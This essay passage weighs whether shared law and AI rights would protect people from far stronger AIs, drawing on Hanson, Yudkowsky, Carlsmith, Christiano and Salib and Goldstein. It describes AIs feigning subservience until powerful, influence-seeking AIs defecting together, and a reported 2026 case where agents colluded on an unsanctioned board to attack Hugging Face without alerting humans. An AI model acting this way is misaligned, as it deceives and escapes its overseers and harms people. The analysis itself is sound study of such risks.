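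In Lantz's account, Hanson's greatest fear is that people will keep their descendants close to home to stop them from changing, and that civilisation will slowly decay. He would rather have descendants who fill a million galaxies, even if they are very weird by present standards. This disagreement is about what makes a future good, and better courts wouldn't settle it. *Disentangling our terminal and instrumental values* describes Yudkowsky's values as harder to satisfy than Hanson's. Its author decides to lean a little towards Hanson on those preferences about descendants that he holds only as means to other ends. Leaning that way is sensible for someone whose preferences are flexible, but Yudkowsky regards his as ends in themselves.

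Vladimir Nesov, in *Value deathism*, objected to Hanson's view that changed values in descendants would be "ok (if not ideal)". Nesov compared this to making peace with death because it seems unavoidable. He argued that a slow change in values feels more normal than a sudden one but can do just as much harm to the future. A commenter suggested that Hanson and Yudkowsky were discussing different things. Hanson's examples involve the values of particular societies, while Yudkowsky worries about losing a core common to all human civilisations, which includes not stabbing someone who has just saved your life. The distinction helps Yudkowsky, because Hanson's examples don't show that people would be content to lose that core. But nobody in the exchange says precisely what the core contains, and Hanson thinks anthropology shows that human values vary enormously.

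### The charge of fearing strangers

Hanson had another explanation for the worry about AI values. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wanted progress to slow until people knew how to give AIs stable and desirable goals. In a comment on their paper, *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson (2012) argued, as he would again in 2023, that fast change sets people against more powerful descendants with different values, whether or not those descendants are machines. He called people who would sacrifice growth to prevent unwanted changes in values "value totalitarians", and he was wary of the power they would need to stop every other team from building AIs. He still thought their approach deserved consideration.

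The person who reposted Hanson's comment online answered that you can also call a computer virus your descendant, but you needn't treat it like a child. Someone has to show that AIs resemble children in the ways that matter. Makers also can't avoid shaping an AI. If one method produces a friendly AI and another an unfriendly one, choosing either determines what the AI will be like, and choosing the easier one isn't more respectful.

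The fullest treatment of Hanson's charge is Carlsmith's *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), one of his essays on "Otherness and control in the age of AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) As he reconstructs the charge, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill, steal and create a worthless future. Hanson denies that AIs differ from future humans in these respects, so he attributes the extra fear to prejudice in favour of one's own group.

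Carlsmith rejects much of this. Yudkowsky and others like him care about the welfare of conscious AIs and don't mind that they run on silicon. Some differences also justify fear, such as a neighbour's liking for murder. Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that companies will train AIs to fit into human jobs to the claim that the AIs will have values like ours. An employee can do a job well for reasons unrelated to the employer's welfare.

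Carlsmith also argues that choosing an AI's values isn't always brainwashing. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. If you divert it to a button that will create Bill, who follows moral rules, you haven't brainwashed Sally. But he admits that present-day AI training looks less like choosing which mind to create and raises more serious worries about brainwashing.

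Hanson often asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. We are, but Carlsmith points out that almost any creature is glad to have the values it has, including one that wants to maximise suffering. Carlsmith would ask whether the Greeks, after reflection, would be glad that our values differ from theirs. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, it was good by Aristotle's own standards that later generations abolished it. Hanson can't easily defend changes in values this way, because he thinks they come mainly from competition and circumstance, and little from reason. On his account, the Greeks might be horrified by us even after careful thought, which gives us no reason to welcome descendants who would horrify us in the same way.

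Carlsmith does accept Hanson's uncomfortable point that if future humans' values would drift until their world was worthless to us, people who care about the future have a reason to control human descendants too. In the next essay, Carlsmith applies the fragility argument to people alive today. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition or life inside an experience machine, which by Yudkowsky's examples should make their ideal futures nearly worthless to him. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect happiness might have the same problem with each other. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that people should trust nobody else with great power, and should not even trust themselves after reading a book that changed their minds.

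Carlsmith doesn't go that far. He expects that many humans would create something far better than paperclips. That may be because people's values converge when they reflect, but he says nobody has shown this. If the differences between people's values wouldn't ruin the future, an AI with slightly wrong values might also be less dangerous than Yudkowsky fears.

### Hanson's reply in 2025

Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, made a similar argument against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In his summary, the book argues that you can predict little about what a mind will want later from how it was trained, just as you could not have predicted from natural selection that people would come to love ice cream or contraception. The book concludes that powerful AIs will want strange things, and that killing people will help them get most of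 those things. Hanson objects that this proves too much, since it would apply to any descendants whom training or selection had changed.

Hanson is right that nothing in his summary is specific to machines. But the passages he quotes also stress how alien an AI's psychology would be, whereas human children inherit a human body and brain. He replies that culture makes people very pliable too. This makes children and AIs less different, but a difference remains because every culture he can point to has shaped people with the same kind of brain.

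Hanson also suspects that people can predict something about a mind from its training. Falk Lieder supported this point when a reader reposted Hanson's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026. Lieder argued that a taste for ice cream was predictable, because evolution gave people rough detectors for useful things like calories, and new products can set those detectors off. He thought developers might foresee and prevent similar mistakes in AIs. Erich Grunewald answered that this reasoning works for simple cases but would never have let anyone predict poetry, chess or monasticism. He thought developers might learn from Lieder's account that training will go wrong somewhere, but not where.

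Developers would not need such predictions if they could correct an AI's odd wants as they appeared. Hanson expects that developers may have a long time to watch how AIs behave and reward the behavior they like. But Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI might act subservient while weak, then pursue its own version of subservience once it has the power.

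## Would law protect people once AIs are far stronger?

Yudkowsky and Soares worry about what an AI will do once it no longer needs to act subservient. Hanson's case for law must also hold at that point, when people could no longer win a fight against it.

### What a weak party can bargain for

Suppose people and an AI dispute 100 units of resources, and a fight would destroy 20 of them. If each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, each can expect 40 from fighting. Neither would accept a deal for less than 40, so any deal that gives people between 40 and 60 suits both. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, adapts this example from the economist Christopher Blattman.

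The same arithmetic gives very different results if the AI is stronger:

| AI's chance of winning | Units a fight destroys | What people expect from fighting | What people get from a deal that suits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 99% | 20 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 20.8 |
| 99% | 1 | 0.99 | about 1 to 2 |

The gap between the worst and best deals for people equals what a fight would destroy. As long as fighting destroys something, some deal leaves both sides better off than a fight would. But an AI that wins 99% of fights can probably win them without destroying much, which leaves people in the bottom row. They might still live well on 1% of a vast economy, though they would have little say in it. Efficiency wouldn't help them much either, because people who own little can't pay much to stop a policy.

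An AI that is still getting stronger causes another problem. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a fight today, but everyone knows that the AI will win 99% of fights in ten years. People can expect 40 if they fight now. If they wait, the AI can renegotiate and leave them with at most 20.8. It might promise them 45 forever, but it would have good reason to break its word later, so people may prefer to strike first. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides Trap, after the historian who blamed a war on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens.

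Economic growth could make waiting worthwhile. If peace quadruples the resources to 400 and a fight would still destroy a fifth of them, people who wait could get anything from 3.2 to 83.2. Much of that range is better than 40, but people would need something other than their own strength to get more than 40. Hanson thinks a shared law could secure it for them.

### Taking from people alone

Hanson expects AIs to leave human property alone because they rely on the same law to protect their property from each other. This protection is weaker if the strong can easily rob one group without frightening everyone else. That is presumably easiest when outsiders know they will never belong to the group and don't depend on its members for trade or credit. AIs will never become human, so the line between robbing humans and robbing AIs would be clear. Hanson's advice to mix humans and AIs would help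 by making AIs depend more on humans for trade and credit. For example, an AI that has lent money against a woman's house loses its security if someone confiscates the house.

Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition. Inquisitors seized the assets of rich merchants they suspected of secretly practising Judaism, and used the money to find more victims. When a merchant was imprisoned, foreigners could not recover what they had lent him, so they became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general.

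This supports Hanson's claim that expropriation frightens people other than its victims. But the seizures continued because the Inquisition kept the money while the whole country bore the loss of trade. In Emmer's account, even the king and the nobility could do little to stop them. So AIs that would lose from expropriating humans would also need enough power to prevent it.

The treatment of the Cherokee in Georgia is a harder case for Hanson. The state distributed Cherokee land to white settlers by lottery in 1832, and federal troops drove most of the remaining Cherokee out in 1838. Settlers kept buying, selling and mortgaging land under the same law as before. The seizure gave them new titles to defend and little reason to fear for the titles they already held.

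Salib and Goldstein also give a more hopeful example. Foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship lack some or all political rights, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property and contracts become worthless. A government that did so would lose the benefits of dealing with them. Human retirees couldn't count on this protection if they had nothing left to offer AIs.

### One AI or many

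Hanson's argument also works only if there are several AIs that fear each other. If one AI controls everything, it doesn't need courts to protect its property and risks nothing by taking everyone else's.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this possibility, known as foom, on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design could use each improvement to find the next one faster. A single project might then overtake the rest of the world before anyone could respond. He pointed to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain led to abilities that no other ape has.

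Hanson based his forecast on the history of economic growth. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster, but no small group used either to take over the world. Useful ideas leaked, and others copied them or traded for them. He thought a capable mind needs many separate pieces of knowledge, and doubted that one team could produce them faster than everyone else combined. He expected AI to bring another jump in growth, shared among many competing firms and machines.

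Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, argued Yudkowsky's side against Hanson in 2024. Shapira thought a machine could become far better than humanity at finding ways to reach its goals. Hanson put more weight on accumulated culture and on exchange between many parties, and still thought it very unlikely that one system would suddenly take over.

Neither growth history nor human evolution settles whether AI takeoff would be slow. Farmers could not redesign their own brains, the step Yudkowsky cares about, and no competitors were copying the improvements that evolution produced. But Hanson's case for law requires more than a slow takeoff. Salib and Goldstein point out that millions of copies of one AI may act as a single decision-maker if they have the same goals and can coordinate. A world with millions of AIs might then contain only a few independent parties with a stake in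 the law.

### Can owners hold AI agents to their tasks?

People could lose control even without foom. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described two ways this might happen gradually. In one, AIs become very good at pursuing goals that people can measure but that differ from what people want. For example, a police department might use AI to reduce the number of reported crimes while actual crime rises. As AIs take over more of the economy, people find it harder to notice or correct such failures.

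In Christiano's other scenario, training produces some AIs that seek influence. They behave well as long as this gets them more influence. Then a war or natural disaster disrupts society, and many of them stop cooperating at about the same time. This would weaken Hanson's argument that a first seizure of property is hard to coordinate. If every AI can see that the courts have stopped working, the AIs may not need to agree on a plan before they start taking property.

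Hanson replied the same year in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. He took Christiano to be claiming that agents serve their employers much worse as they become more capable, and said the economics of agency doesn't support this. Economists have long studied employers, or "principals", who can't fully observe what their agents do. Agents can use this to get extra pay or other advantages, called "agency rents". A principal may lose something this way, but an agent's greater intelligence doesn't by itself make the loss catastrophic, and people already hire lawyers and doctors who know far more than they do.

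Suppose an agent could steal $100 and has a 50% chance of getting caught, in which case it would keep the money but lose its job. To make honesty worthwhile, the job must be worth at least $200 more than the agent's next-best option. If the agent becomes clever enough to cut the chance of getting caught to 1%, that figure rises to $10,000. Greater ability therefore makes little difference unless it outpaces monitoring.

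Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed this literature in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They found it consistent with Christiano's story but not very informative about it. Its models rarely involve agents far more capable than their principals, and they generally assume that someone can enforce the contract. Hanson can fairly use these models to argue that smart agents aren't automatically ruinous, but the models can't show that enforcement would survive if the agents became stronger than the courts.

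AIs could improve monitoring by watching each other, but they won't necessarily do so unprompted. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI let outside researchers investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent declined, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, but METR found none that tried to alert a human.

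So having many agents doesn't guarantee that some will stop the others. But these agents differed from the AIs Hanson has in mind. Most were copies of the same model and were trying to fool the same test. They owned nothing, and no court could fine them. The break-in is therefore weak evidence of what separately owned AIs would do if they had savings to lose. It casts more doubt on Hanson's hope that rules among AIs will also cover outsiders, because the agents often respected each other's requests to hold off while they attacked someone else's servers.

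### Giving AIs something to lose

Salib and Goldstein would let capable AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who wrongfully harms them, as corporations already can. The proposal resembles Hanson's wish for people and AIs to share institutions, but Salib and Goldstein base it on theories of war and contract and don't present it as an extension of his work.

They begin with current law, under which an AI is its owner's property. A company has reason to delete or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, and the AI has reason to resist. If it resists, the government will probably help the company. Each side can try to disable the other permanently or leave it alone, with these illustrative payoffs:

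| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by leaving them alone. If they leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. The AI therefore does better by attacking, whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. Each ends up with 1,000 when both could have had 3,000, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

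Forbidding people to delete AIs while still letting them make AIs work doesn't reliably help either. The AI would rather attack unless humans left it more than 1,000, and humans would do better to leave it alone unless they kept more than 3,000 themselves. Both conditions can be met if the two sides have 5,000 to divide, but not if they have only 3,999.

Trade is different because it creates something new to divide. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, for example. In Salib and Goldstein's model, honest trade gives each side 3, while someone who cheats gets 5 if there are no courts. If the victim can sue, the cheat gets only 2, so both sides keep the deal. A court can enforce a contract for a vaccine, but it couldn't enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, because the court wouldn't survive the breach. The two sides can also keep trading, whereas a successful attack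 ends all future trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a surprise attack.

This calculation treats a gain in the distant future as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just mean more trades were needed. But with their numbers, even a small discount can make trade worse than attack, however long the trading lasts. If each trade is worth 1% less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth only 3/0.01, or 300. Trade beats a surprise attack only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. With one trade a day, an AI would have to value a gain a year away at least about 80% as much as the same gain today. That seems possible for a patient AI, but not for one that expects its owner to replace it next month.

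Peace also depends on each side trusting the other, since attacking is still the best response to an attack. If endless trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice for an AI only if it thinks humans are more than 50% likely to stay peaceful. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to about 17%. Salib and Goldstein hope that legal rights would build trust by showing AIs that humans intend to cooperate.

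### When people have little left to sell

The model covers AIs that could harm humanity but would risk serious losses in a fight. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an interview with Filan, Salib agreed that there is no prisoner's dilemma if an AI is so strong that it has nothing to fear from people. According to the article, rights would not help if the first candidates for them were that powerful, because "[w]e are dead either way."

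Salib and Goldstein think this would apply only to an extraordinarily powerful AI, one that could win with little loss before people could destroy the things it wanted, or that faced so few limits that it had no use for trade, or both. They think trade could stay useful for a long time because of comparative advantage, which can make it worthwhile to hire someone who is worse than you at a job. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would give up $500 of legal work. She does better to pay an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long.

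An AI might likewise pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its computing power for something more valuable. This works if the AI is short of computer chips, because people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, it competes with people for something they need to survive. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

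Hanson expects that once AIs are far more capable, people will have few skills to sell and will live on what they own. Salib and Goldstein say AIs might trade with people for land and other resources, but once AIs had the resources they wanted, the rights would protect people only if human labour remained valuable. On this argument, the people Hanson describes would therefore have the least protection. They would have to rely on AIs needing the shared law to deal with each other.

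Another objection is that AIs could use their earnings to buy weapons or make themselves smarter. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI capable of becoming dangerous with a little money could probably get that money without legal rights, for example by persuading people to help. They expect rights to reduce the danger more often than increase it. They would also take rights away from any AI that used its wealth to become better able to harm humans, and would deny AIs the right to copy or improve themselves. AIs would have something to lose if they broke these rules, but someone would still have to catch them and enforce the penalty.

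### When AIs write the law

That someone may be an AI. Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argues in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) that AIs will have to follow laws and will use contracts and courts for their own purposes, but will also help to write, interpret and enforce the law. Kolt thinks people can still shape this process, though in the long run they may have to share that work with AIs.

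This makes Hanson's safeguard less secure, because AIs could take human property without breaking the law or singling humans out. Suppose they passed a 3% annual tax on the value of all land. An AI company earning 10% a year from its land could easily pay. A retired woman with no income would have to sell some of her land every year, and after 50 years she would have about a fifth left. The tax would apply equally to everyone, and no AI would have reason to think its own property rights were in danger.
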